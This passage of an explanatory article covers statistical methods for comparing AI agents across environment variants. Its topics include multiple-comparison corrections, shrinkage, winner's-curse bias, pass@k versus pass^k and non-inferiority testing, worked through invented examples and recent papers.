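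Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between hypotheses. Suppose agents A, B and C are compared in pairs. If one pair truly differs, at least one other pair must differ too, because two agents that both equal a third also equal each other. After one significant result, at most one true null hypothesis remains, so the last two tests can each use the full 5% level. Holm's procedure tests the first of those two at 2.5%.

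Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for tests with at least 30 items and Shaffer for smaller ones. On real benchmark data with ten items, Romano–Wolf's chance of a false finding was 7.8%. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer for larger tests if any condition has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, such as 47 passes and three failures. For confidence intervals that should all be correct together, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction. With 12 intervals, it sets the error rate for each at 1 − 0.95^(1/12), or 0.43%, slightly looser than Bonferroni's 0.42%.

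In the developer's grid, whether B beats A with a dark theme has no logical bearing on whether it does so with larger text, so Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm. With 50 tasks per variant, these recommendations would make Romano–Wolf the default, but its power in the simulations was no higher than Shaffer's. Holm is a sensible choice because it is simpler than Romano–Wolf and loses little power when the correlation between variants is weak.

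### Corrections can't repair faulty p-values

Multiple-comparison corrections assume the p-values are valid. If the test that produced them uses the wrong standard error, a strict limit on false positives offers much less protection than it appears to.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six AI models tools for accessing sensitive data and measured how often each avoided forbidden tool calls under three sets of standing instructions: neutral, stressing safety, or encouraging tool use. Comparing the instructions in pairs for each model gave 18 planned tests. All 18 were significant at the 5% level, and 16 remained significant after Bonferroni correction, which required a p-value below 0.0028. The other two had p-values of 0.007 and 0.017. Both would have been significant under Holm's method, because its thresholds for the two largest p-values are 0.025 and 0.05.

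However, the researchers ran every configuration three times, and their tests treated the repeats as independent, which they acknowledge makes the standard errors too small. If the three results had a correlation of 0.7, the true standard error would be about 1.55 times the assumed one, and a result exactly at the Bonferroni limit would have a true p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold without any correction. When Cartagena and Teixeira kept only one run per configuration, 13 of the 16 findings remained significant. This check doesn't remove all the dependence, because each scenario still appears in two wordings. The tests also ignored that the same scenarios appear under all three sets of instructions, an omission that normally makes standard errors too large. The larger effects are convincing despite these problems, but the exact count of 16 significant findings is not reliable.

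A test can also go wrong if its null hypothesis assumes too much. Suppose a dark theme and larger text each lower success by 10 points, and together by 20. The combination is worse than either change alone, but there is no interaction because the effects add up. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, found that audits of bias in language models often make this mistake with combinations of identities. They asked models to rate 10,000 invented people and tested 738 pairs of attributes, such as a particular gender with a particular religion. To check the methods, they used the models' real answers to build data sets that kept the effect of each attribute but contained no interactions.

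The common approach flags a combination if it is further from the average than either attribute alone, and judges significance by shuffling the identities. Shuffling removes the separate effects as well as any interaction, so ordinary addition looks surprising. This approach produced an average of 66.1 false findings per data set. Rahul and colleagues instead used a maximum-statistic method:

1. Predict each person's ratings by adding up the effects of the separate attributes.
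2. Flip the signs of the prediction errors at random and add them back, which preserves the separate effects but cancels interactions.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times, measuring how far each pair of attributes departs from its prediction.
4. Standardise these distances, and flag a pair only if it exceeds 95% of the largest values from the repetitions.

This reduced the average to 0.09 false findings per data set. When the researchers planted interactions of known size, the new method found 84% of them, while the older criterion found 32%, even when it used the improved way of judging significance.

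The new method still didn't control errors perfectly. It made at least one false finding in 8.7% of data sets, and in 20% when the ratings were rounded to whole points on a questionnaire scale, because rounding creates small interactions. Success rates have a similar problem. If two changes each lower an agent's success rate from 50% to 20%, the two together cannot lower it by 60 points, so an interaction in percentage points is unavoidable.

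Rahul and colleagues also tested a regression that analyses each questionnaire item separately and applies a Bonferroni correction. With the same correction, it produced false findings in every data set when its standard errors assumed equal noise everywhere, but in 3.3% of data sets when they allowed the noise to differ. A developer can run a similar check by removing the interactions from a real grid of agent results, adding a few of known size, and checking which interactions the planned analysis reports.

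### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to the aim of these corrections. Two agents almost never have exactly the same success rate under a variant, so few null hypotheses are strictly true. The more serious mistakes are getting the direction of a difference wrong or greatly exaggerating its size. Corrections such as Bonferroni leave an exaggerated estimate unchanged and widen the interval around it, which also hides real effects. In one example, a programme for premature babies run at eight sites, uncorrected tests found an effect at seven sites, Benjamini–Hochberg at six and Bonferroni at five.

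Gelman and colleagues recommend a hierarchical model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average. For agents A and B, the shrunken gain under one variant is roughly

w × (gain under that variant) + (1 − w) × (average gain), with w = s²/(s² + SE²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true gains across variants and SE is the standard error of the gain under one variant, about 10.6 points in the running example. Suppose B gains 40 points with larger text and 10 points on average. If s is 5 points, w is 0.18 and the estimate shrinks to about 15 points. If s is 20 points, w is 0.78 and the estimate shrinks only to about 33. A surprising result therefore counts for less when the variants otherwise seem alike.

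Hierarchical models often control false findings well. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) simulated trials with several outcomes and found that a hierarchical model's family-wise error rate fell as the number of outcomes grew, even though the threshold for each outcome stayed the same.

 The rate stayed below the intended 2.5% throughout.

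One objection to shrinkage is that it doesn't guarantee an error rate. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) favours shrinkage but acknowledges that, before an experiment, its false-positive rate can only be estimated by simulation, and that s is hard to estimate from a few comparisons. Using a Bayesian method isn't enough by itself. *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors* (2022) shows that some Bayesian comparisons of groups need adjusted prior probabilities to reduce false findings when all the groups are equal. *Doublethink* (2023) argues that certain Bayesian tests do control the family-wise error rate, but for regression it derives the false-positive rate in the limit of large samples.

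The running example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose B's true gains average 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the developer knows both figures. If B's true gain under one variant is zero, shrinkage pulls the estimate towards 10, and the 95% interval would lie entirely above zero about 36% of the time. But if the model is right, only about 2% of variants would have a true gain of zero or less, so few of the announced gains would be false. A developer who needs protection for each individual variant should use Holm. Shrunken estimates are usually better for judging how large the gains are, because the largest raw gaps tend to be exaggerated.

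### Opening individual variants only after an overall test

The developer's plan already has one primary test, of B's average gain over all variants, which can serve as a gate for the variant tests. The developer runs the primary test at the full 5% level and, only if the result is significant, tests the 12 variants with Holm, also at 5%. The chance of any false finding among all 13 tests is still at most 5%. If B's true average gain is zero, a false finding requires a false positive on the primary test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the average gain is real, a significant primary result is correct, and Holm keeps the chance of any false finding among the variants to at most 5%.

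The gate reduces power only slightly when B's gains are mostly in the same direction, because the overall test can detect a gain of about 11 points in the running example, compared with 39 points for a single variant after correction. But if B gains 20 points under half the variants and loses 20 under the other half, the average is zero and the gate will usually block the tests of individual variants. A developer who expects such a pattern can use a different overall test that keeps gains and losses from canceling out. It adds up the squares of the 12 ratios from the maximum-statistic method and compares the total with the totals from the swapped results.

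An intermediate level helps when single variants have too little data. Suppose the 12 variants consist of three themes, three text sizes, three starting screens and three contact lists:

1. Test the average gain over all 12 variants at 0.05. If it isn't significant, stop.
2. Test the average gain for each of the four variant types at 0.05/4 = 0.0125.
3. Within each type that succeeds, test the three variants at 0.05/12 = 0.0042.

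The limit for single variants is at least as strict as under Bonferroni, but the developer may be able to say that B is better with changed themes even if no single theme is significant. If we ignore the first gate, the test for one type can detect a gain of about 21 points. *Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference* (2021) proves that a top-down procedure of this kind controls the family-wise error rate and gives a more powerful rule for passing unused parts of the 5% down to smaller groups.

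If some variants matter more than others, the developer can put them in a fixed order and test each at the full 5%, stopping at the first non-significant result. *Bayesian Multivariate Probability of Success Using Historical Data* (2020) notes that this can be more powerful than Bonferroni or Holm but requires knowing in advance which effects are likely to be significant. In the invented list, suppose the planned order begins with the variants ranked 1, 4, 7 and 9. The first three are significant, including the one with a p-value of 0.041, which was not significant under any other correction. The fourth has a p-value of 0.18, so testing stops there, and the developer can't claim a significant result for the variant with a p-value of 0.0031 because it came later in the order.

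## Reporting average, best and worst scores of a grid

Suppose the developer has finished the full test of agents A and B and has one gain for each of the 12 variants. These invented gains are 28, 24, 20, 18, 14, 12, 10, 8, 4, 0, −6 and −12 percentage points, which average 10. The announcement could lead with the average, the 28-point gain under larger text, or the 12-point loss when the contact list has 50 entries. Only the average is unbiased without correction. The other two are extreme partly because of luck, so they exaggerate how much B gains or loses under those variants.

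### Choosing the weights of the average

*AgentPerturb* (2026) gives every variant equal weight by design. It runs each of 25 tasks once under each of 12 kinds of change, or 300 changed runs per model on each of its two benchmarks. D'Oro and colleagues give equal weight to each of DigiWorld's 15 apps. The shopping app has 58 task templates and the music app has 14, so equal weighting keeps the shopping app from dominating the result but makes one music template count about four times as much as one shopping template.

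To predict how often users will succeed, the average should weight each variant by how often users encounter it. Suppose half of all use happens with the dark theme, under which B gained 24 points, and the other 11 variants share the rest equally. B's average gain is then 16 points instead of 10. This weighted average is less precise because half its weight falls on one cell of 50 tasks. For a claim about these 12 variants, the standard error rises from 3.7 points to 5.8 under the cautious variance components used earlier. Running the dark theme several times per task would recover some of the lost precision.

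A single average with weights fixed in advance needs no correction for the number of cells, because it gives only one chance of a false finding whether it covers 12 cells or 1,000. A developer who computes both the 10-point and the 16-point average and reports the larger has two chances of a false finding.

An average can also hide a variant under which B is worse. If B gains 13 points under 11 variants and loses 23 under the twelfth, its average gain is still 10 points. A separate test of the twelfth variant, with 50 tasks and a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, would detect a 23-point loss only about a quarter of the time.

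Rabanser and colleagues found that most models score near the maximum under tool failures and environment changes but differ widely when the instructions are reworded. An agent with scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 on these three would average 0.9, which hides its weakness on reworded instructions. In *AgentPerturb*, Kimi-K3 was the most robust of ten models on one benchmark but ranked near the middle on the other, though with 25 tasks in each, part of the difference may be chance. The developer should therefore publish the scores for all 12 cells next to the average.

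### How much the best and worst cells exaggerate

Suppose B is no better than A under any variant, so every measured gain is noise. Dividing each gain by its standard error gives 12 roughly independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest draw is below x only if all 12 are, which has probability Φ(x)¹², where Φ(x) is the chance that one draw is below x. The average of the largest draw is therefore

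∫ x × 12 Φ(x)¹¹ φ(x) dx = 1.63,

where φ is the normal density. One cell's gain has a standard error of about 10.6 points in the running example, so the best of 12 variants will show an average gain of about 17 points when no gain exists.

| Variants | Average of the largest error, in standard errors | Apparent gain under the best variant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 17 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 27 points |
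| 1,000 | 3.24 | 34 points |

By symmetry, the worst of the 12 variants will show a loss of about 17 points on average. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in league tables of neighbourhoods and firms, where estimates for low-ranked entries are too low.

The exaggeration is smaller when the variants truly differ, because the best cell is then more likely to be the best for a good reason. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. With s for the standard deviation of the true gains and SE for the standard error of one cell, the largest of 12 measured gains exceeds its own true value by an average of

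1.63 × SE² / √(s² + SE²).

This is 15.6 points if s is 5 points, and 8.1 points if s is 20.

Selection can also distort a single result. Suppose a change truly lowers success by 10 points, the standard error is 10 points, and the developer reports the result only if it is positive. The same paper's calculation implies that the reported result is about 15 points too high on average, so the change appears to raise success by about 5 points.

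Leaderboards have the same problem, with models in place of variants. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers estimated the inflation of the top score as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement.
2. Rank the entries on the drawn tasks. Record how far the winner's score on them exceeds its score on all 500.
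3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the excess, and multiply by √(268/500), because a smaller set of tasks has more noise.

The bootstrap draws fewer than 500 tasks because some of the observed gaps between close competitors are luck. An ordinary bootstrap would treat those gaps as real and could misjudge the inflation. The correction was 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked entries on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, for 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The developer could apply the same method to the grid by drawing tasks and keeping each task's 12 gains together.

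### Correcting the best score

The most direct remedy is to choose the best variant with one half of the tasks and measure its gain with the other half. Suppose the 50 tasks split like this:

| Variant | Gain on tasks 1–25 | Gain on tasks 26–50 | Gain on all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger text | 40 points | 16 points | 28 points |
| Dark theme | 20 points | 28 points | 24 points |

If larger text has the largest gain in the first half, the developer reports its second-half gain of 16 points. This figure comes from different tasks, so luck in the first half can't inflate it. But with 25 tasks, the standard error is 15 points, so the 95% interval runs from −15 to 47 points.

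Cross-fitting uses each half once to pick a variant and once to estimate the gain. If the dark theme has the largest gain in the second half, the developer takes its first-half gain of 20 points and averages it with the 16, which gives 18. This average estimates the gain under whichever variant a 25-task test would pick, not under larger text specifically. It also depends on how the tasks happened to be split. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces that dependence by averaging over several splits in evaluating AI systems whose developers have tuned the prompts.

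The table compares splitting with other remedies for the 28-point gain. It assumes that gains are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of 10.6 points. For shrinkage, it also assumes that s is known to be 5 points.

| Method | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28 | 7 to 49 |
| Splitting | 16 | −15 to 47 |
| Simultaneous intervals | 28 | −2 to 58 |
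| Conditional inference | 11 | −77 to 46 |
| Hybrid inference | 11 | −9 to 47 |
| Shrinkage | 13 | 2 to 25 |

**Simultaneous intervals** all contain their true scores in at least 95% of tests, so the best variant's interval is valid however the developer chose that variant. Its observed score is still higher than its true score on average.

**Conditional inference** takes into account that the developer reports larger text only because its gain beat the runner-up's 24 points. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) treats the winning result as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up. The estimate is the true gain that would make the observed 28 points the median of that distribution. If the true gain were 11.4 points, a measured gain would exceed 24 about 12% of the time and 28 about 6% of the time. Half of the winning results would therefore exceed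 28, so the estimate is 11.4. The interval is very wide because a winner just above the cut-off is compatible with almost any low or negative true gain.

Under a rule in *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), the winner's p-value must be less than 0.05 times the next smallest to be significant at the 5% level. Here the next smallest one-sided p-value is 0.012, so the winner's would have to be below 0.0006, but it is 0.004.

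**Hybrid inference**, which Andrews and colleagues recommend as the default, prevents such extreme intervals. It first computes a very wide simultaneous interval, using a tenth of the permitted error rate, and then applies the conditional method only to values inside it. Its guarantee is weaker than the conditional method's, because the interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average over all the variants that might have won, but not necessarily in the cases where larger text wins.

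**Shrinkage** pulls the estimate towards the average gain, as described earlier for separate variants. It gives the shortest interval here, but only because it assumes that the true gains follow a normal distribution. In a study of neighbourhoods by Andrews and colleagues, intervals from this kind of model contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city. A robustness test could easily violate the assumption, for instance if 11 variants are harmless and one makes the agent fail completely. Shrinkage would then make that failure look milder than it is.

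Correcting for selection changes little when the winner is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues reanalysed a trial of job training at 13 US sites, in which the San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years. A later attempt to replicate the programme at 12 other sites found no benefit. Selection does not seem to explain the difference, because correcting for it changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3. No other site had come close to San Jose's result. The conditional and hybrid intervals were within about 4% of the ordinary interval's length, while the simultaneous interval was 47% longer.

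Choosing a winner and estimating its value can call for different methods. In simulations based on the training data, choosing the site with only half of the data lowered the chosen site's average benefit by over a quarter. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared the remedies in simulated experiments and found that none was always best. Using all the data without correction was best for choosing the winner. For estimating its value, cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar, and no correction was needed when they were far apart. With pass-or-fail outcomes and small samples, the intervals from splitting and from the hybrid method contained the true value less often than intended, which is a reason to treat those rows of the table as approximate with only 50 tasks.

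Shrinkage gives the developer the most useful estimate of the gain under larger text, while the simultaneous interval is the safer basis for a public claim. If larger text matters commercially, it would be better to run both agents under that variant on new tasks. With 100 new tasks, the standard error would be 7.5 points, and the result would need no correction.

### Worst results and grids of different sizes

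Noise distorts a task's worst result even more than a variant's. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task under every variant. With one rollout per variant, it passes all 12 variants of a task only 0.8¹², or 7%, of the time, so the measured worst success rate, averaged over tasks, will be about 7%. With five rollouts per variant, that figure rises to 49%, which is 31 points below the true worst rate of 80%.

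Worst scores from grids of different sizes aren't comparable, and noise alone can make them differ widely. If an agent has a 70% success rate under every variant and is tested on 50 tasks per variant, its lowest score will average about 59% in a grid of 12 variants, 54% in a grid of 100 and 49% in a grid of 1,000, even though it is equally robust in all three. More rollouts reduce this noise, but if the variants truly differ, they can't make the grids comparable on their own, because a larger grid is more likely to include a very hard variant.

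To compare the worst score of a 100-variant grid with that of a 12-variant grid, the developer can repeatedly draw 12 of the 100 variants at random and average the lowest score from each draw. This works only if both grids sample the same kinds of change and have the same number of tasks and rollouts per cell, since cells with fewer tasks or rollouts have noisier scores and lower minimums.

A low percentile, such as the score that 10% of variants fall below, is a steadier summary than the minimum because it doesn't keep falling as the grid grows. For DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues similarly report the 90th percentile of the changes in success rate instead of the largest change. But noise still affects a percentile, because it widens the spread of the measured gains. If B's true gains average 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, a tenth of them are below 3.6 points, while a tenth of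 the measured gains are below −5. With only 12 variants, the tenth percentile also lies between the two lowest results, so it is hardly more stable than the minimum.

### Best and worst over repeated attempts

Developers also report extremes over repeated attempts at the same task in the same environment. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent passes a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then for that task

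pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

Because p is unknown, developers estimate both measures from more than k attempts. The estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain at least one pass, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only passes. For example, if an agent passes 7 of 10 attempts, there are 252 ways to select five of them. All 252 contain at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. Only 21 contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or 8%. Inserting 0.7 into the formula for pass^5 would give 17%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average. Unlike the score of the best cell, the estimates from counting have no selection bias, because they include every selection instead of only the best one.

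Bjarnason and colleagues computed both measures for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, using ten attempts per task.

| Model and harness | One attempt | Any of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview solves 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. A score therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts and whether one or all of them had to succeed. The other two rates can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% every time. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

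### Why a blind script can match pass@k

On a deterministic benchmark, each task starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same result. Suppose someone runs an agent k times on every task and saves the actions from one successful attempt, if there was one. A script then repeats those actions without looking at the screen. D'Oro and colleagues prove that the script's expected score equals the agent's pass@k:

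1. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of passing task i. All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the script has a successful recording with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
2. If it has a recording, it passes, because the same actions from the same starting state give the same result. If it has none, it fails.
3. The script's chance of passing task i is therefore 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The average over tasks is pass@k.

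The script's expected score is never lower than the agent's, because (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ is never larger than 1 − pᵢ. It is higher whenever k is above 1 and the agent's success on some task is uncertain. With enough recordings, even a weak agent yields a nearly perfect script. If the agent passes each task one time in ten, a script made from 50 attempts per task has an expected score of 99.5%.

D'Oro and colleagues built three scripts, including the OSWorld script described earlier, each from the attempts of the best model on its benchmark.

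| Benchmark | Model | Model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from a fixed state, apart from small glitches. The MobileWorld result covers 96 of its 201 tasks, because the rest needed outside services or were unreliable. On DigiWorld, the configuration changes between attempts, so the recorded taps usually land in the wrong place. The script still passed simple tasks such as logging out, where the button doesn't move.

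The proof shows that the earlier warning about scores from fixed environments also applies to pass@k, since a high pass@k is not evidence that an agent can adapt.

### When pass@k is the right measure

Pass@k was designed for code generation, where it describes a sensible way to work. A programmer can generate five programs, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. The failed programs do no harm, and the saved program would pass again, which is useful because the programmer wants to reuse it.

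Neither condition holds for most tasks in apps. An agent that fails to pay Alice may have paid somebody else, so the next attempt would start with a different balance. D'Oro and colleagues therefore argue that such agents should be judged by the success rate of a single attempt. If an agent makes a payment every week, pass^k may matter more, since the user needs every attempt to succeed.

Software repair falls between these cases. A programmer can throw away a bad repair, but may not have a test that identifies the good one. The benchmark uses hidden tests that nobody has for a new bug, so DeepSWE-preview's 52.9% is an upper limit on what a user could get from five attempts. A user who picks one of the five at random can expect 34.4%.

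### A model results table

The table below shows how the developer could report the test of A and B. Each agent made one attempt at each of 50 tasks under each of 12 variants, and four attempts at each task in the clean condition. The intervals use the cautious planning values for the variance, but a real report would estimate it from the results.

| Result | A | B | B minus A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
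| **Average over 12 variants, equal weights (primary)** | 60% | 70% | +10 points | 2 to 18 |
| Clean condition | 66% | 74% | +8 points | −4 to 20 |
| Drop from clean | 6 points | 4 points | −2 points | −15 to 11 |
| Largest gain: larger text | 48% | 76% | +28 points (shrunken: +13) | −2 to 58 |
| Smallest gain: 50 contacts | 70% | 58% | −12 points (shrunken: +6) | −42 to 18 |
| Tasks passed under all 12 variants | 4% | 10% | +6 points | −3 to 15 |

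The first row supports the announcement that B succeeds more often than A when the environment changes. Its interval allows for new tasks and new variants of the same kind, but it extends down to 2 points, so the row doesn't establish the five-point gain that would justify replacing A. The third row gives no good evidence that B's drop is smaller than A's, so B may just be better overall.

The intervals for the largest and smallest gains are simultaneous, to allow for choosing two variants out of 12. Larger text also produced A's lowest score, 48%, and the long contact list produced B's, 58%. If all 12 variants were equally hard, the lowest scores would still be about 49% and 59% on average, so neither score is evidence that the agent is weak on that variant. The loss with 50 contacts could be noise too, but before switching to B, a user with a long contact list would want the developer to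 retest that variant on new tasks.

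## Showing that performance does not drop

In the results table, agent B passed 74% of its clean rollouts and 70% of those under variants. Suppose this four-point drop has a standard error of 4.5 points. The drop isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with a drop of 11 points, so the developer can't conclude that changes to the environment don't affect B. To show that performance holds up, the developer has to choose the largest drop that users could tolerate and then rule out anything larger.

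### Why a non-significant drop proves little

If a variant truly lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 70%, an ordinary test at the 5% level with 50 independent rollouts in each condition would miss the drop about 79% of the time. With 20 rollouts in each condition, it would miss the drop about 89% of the time. A finding of "no significant drop" should therefore not count as proof of robustness, because smaller tests are more likely to miss a real drop.

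Automatic checks of new agent versions can have the same weakness. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for such checks, takes "no regression" as its null hypothesis. It reports a regression only if the fall in the pass rate is statistically significant and larger than a chosen minimum. This prevents false alarms about trivial changes, but a small test can miss a version that is worse.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested software upgrades for a simulated robot arm. They compared installing every upgrade immediately with a "governed" procedure that checks each upgrade, tries it out first and can restore the old version. After six rounds of upgrades, the arm succeeded on 72.9% of tasks with immediate upgrades and 67.4% with governed ones (p = 0.094, with 15 random seeds paired across the two procedures). The researchers call the success rates comparable in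 the abstract and claim in a figure caption that governance doesn't sacrifice performance.

Qin and colleagues' statistical analysis is more careful. The 95% interval for the effect of governance runs from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.6, which they interpret as consistent with a real but modest loss. They estimate that detecting a gap of this size reliably would take 25 to 30 seeds. If the true gap is close to the observed one, the extra seeds would confirm the loss. Compared with an arm that received no upgrades, which succeeded on 65.5% of tasks, the governed procedure kept only about a quarter of the 7.4-point gain from upgrading. The loss may still be acceptable, because the rate of unsafe activations in the final round was 60% with immediate upgrades and zero with governed ones.

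### Ruling out a drop that matters

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the drop is at least as large as the margin, which is the largest drop the developer is willing to tolerate. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the margin before running the test. Here it is five points.
2. Measure the drop and its standard error, allowing for new tasks and new variants if the claim extends to them.
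3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the measured drop. This gives a one-sided 95% upper limit.
4. Claim that the drop is smaller than five points only if the upper limit is below five.

If the true drop were exactly five points, the upper limit would fall below five in 5% of tests. The table applies the rule to four possible results, starting with agent B's.

| Measured drop | Standard error | Significant drop? | Upper limit | Five-point drop ruled out? |
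|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4.5 points | No | 11.4 points | No |
| 1 point | 2 points | No | 4.3 points | Yes |
| 3 points | 1 point | Yes | 4.6 points | Yes |
| 8 points | 2 points | Yes | 11.3 points | No |

Neither the measured four-point drop nor the one-point drop is statistically significant, but only the one-point result supports a claim of robustness. The three-point drop is real but small enough to tolerate.

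The power calculation is similar to the earlier one for detecting a gain. If the true drop is zero, the developer has at least an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point drop when the standard error is at most 5/(1.645 + 0.84), or about 2.0 points. With independent rollouts and success rates near 70%, this takes about 1,040 rollouts in each condition. If the true drop is two points, it is only three points below the margin, so the test needs almost three times as many rollouts. The European Medicines Agency is stricter for drug trials and requires the whole two-sided 95% interval for the drop to lie below the margin. Meeting that requirement with the same power and a true drop of zero would take a standard error of at most about 1.8 points.

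*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) used a non-inferiority test to compare AI agents with skilled people at working out what an unfamiliar program does. Nine agents each analysed two programs five times, and each analysis could earn up to seven points. With a margin of one point, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were non-inferior to the best human analysts on both programs. These agents could still be somewhat worse than the best analysts, because one point is a seventh of the scale. The result covers only those two programs.

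An equivalence test also rules out an improvement larger than the margin, so it can support the claim that two versions perform the same. The developer runs a non-inferiority test in each direction, and both must pass. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, provides sample sizes for testing whether a compressed model, which needs less memory, matches the original. The formula is

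n = [(1.645 + 0.84) × √d / margin]²,

where d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For the knowledge test MMLU, where d is typically 14%, a margin of two points requires 2,164 questions. Halving the margin quadruples this to 8,656. However, the 0.84 gives 80% power for a single one-sided test. An equivalence test has to pass in both directions, so its power with 2,164 questions is only about 60% when the models are equally accurate. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,000 questions.

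Individual results can also change when the average does not. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had identical accuracy, but in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. An agent whose average does not drop may likewise fail some tasks it used to pass, with gains on other tasks making up the difference.

### Who chooses the margin

A five-point drop means 50 more failures in every 1,000 jobs. That might be acceptable for sorting photos but not for making payments. The developer wants the test to pass, so someone the failures would harm, such as the customer, should also help decide how large a drop is acceptable.

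*Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that in medicine, the margin is the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable in return for other benefits, such as greater safety or lower cost. The European Medicines Agency requires a clinical and statistical justification for each margin and offers no general rule for choosing it. But a 2006 review found a justification in only 20% of trial reports, and reviews in 2010 and 2016 both found one in 46%, according to *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation*.

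A wide margin makes a claim that performance does not drop nearly meaningless. An agent that passes 12% of clean rollouts could lose three-quarters of its successes and still stay within a ten-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a ten-point margin to test whether models do equally well in both languages. All 12 models that scored well enough to be tested passed, although paired tests detected differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them. Both findings can be correct, but the equivalence result is of little use to someone who cares about a four-point difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) set its equivalence margin at five points, which was also its threshold for a meaningful effect. The paper notes that a result can therefore pass the equivalence test even if there is an effect at that threshold.

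*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a 5-point margin in advance and reported the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass. One comparison passed at 5 points, while two others would have needed 7 and 12. Readers who would accept a different margin can use these figures to judge the results, but the developer shouldn't choose the smallest passing margin afterwards and present it as planned.

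Losses within the margin can also add up over successive releases. If each of four new versions is four points worse than the last, all four could pass a test with a five-point margin while the agent loses 16 points in total. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, suggest comparing every release with the same reference version as one way to prevent this.

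### When every variant has to pass

Because an average can hide a large drop under one variant, the developer may want to claim that B loses less than five points under each of the 12 variants. That claim requires B to pass a separate non-inferiority test under every variant. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

None of the 12 tests needs a stricter significance level. Suppose B truly loses eight points with larger text. The claim is then false, and the developer can make it only if the test for larger text passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The claim also requires the other 11 tests to pass, which can't raise that risk. The corrections described earlier are for claims that need only one success among many tests.

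Zhang and colleagues simulated this situation for an upgraded AI model scored separately on 1, 8 or 32 groups, such as languages or types of customer. Each group had 512 examples. In one group, the upgrade was 2.2 points worse, just beyond the two-point tolerance. The table shows how often this harmful upgrade was released under each of two rules.

| Release rule | 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
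|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless some group shows significant harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Release only if every group passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The first rule gets worse as groups are added because it corrects the tests for multiple comparisons, which makes harm harder to detect. The harm in this example was only slightly beyond the tolerance, but the rule can also miss large losses. In another calculation by Zhang and colleagues, the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is five and the standard error is ten. This upgrade would pass the first rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

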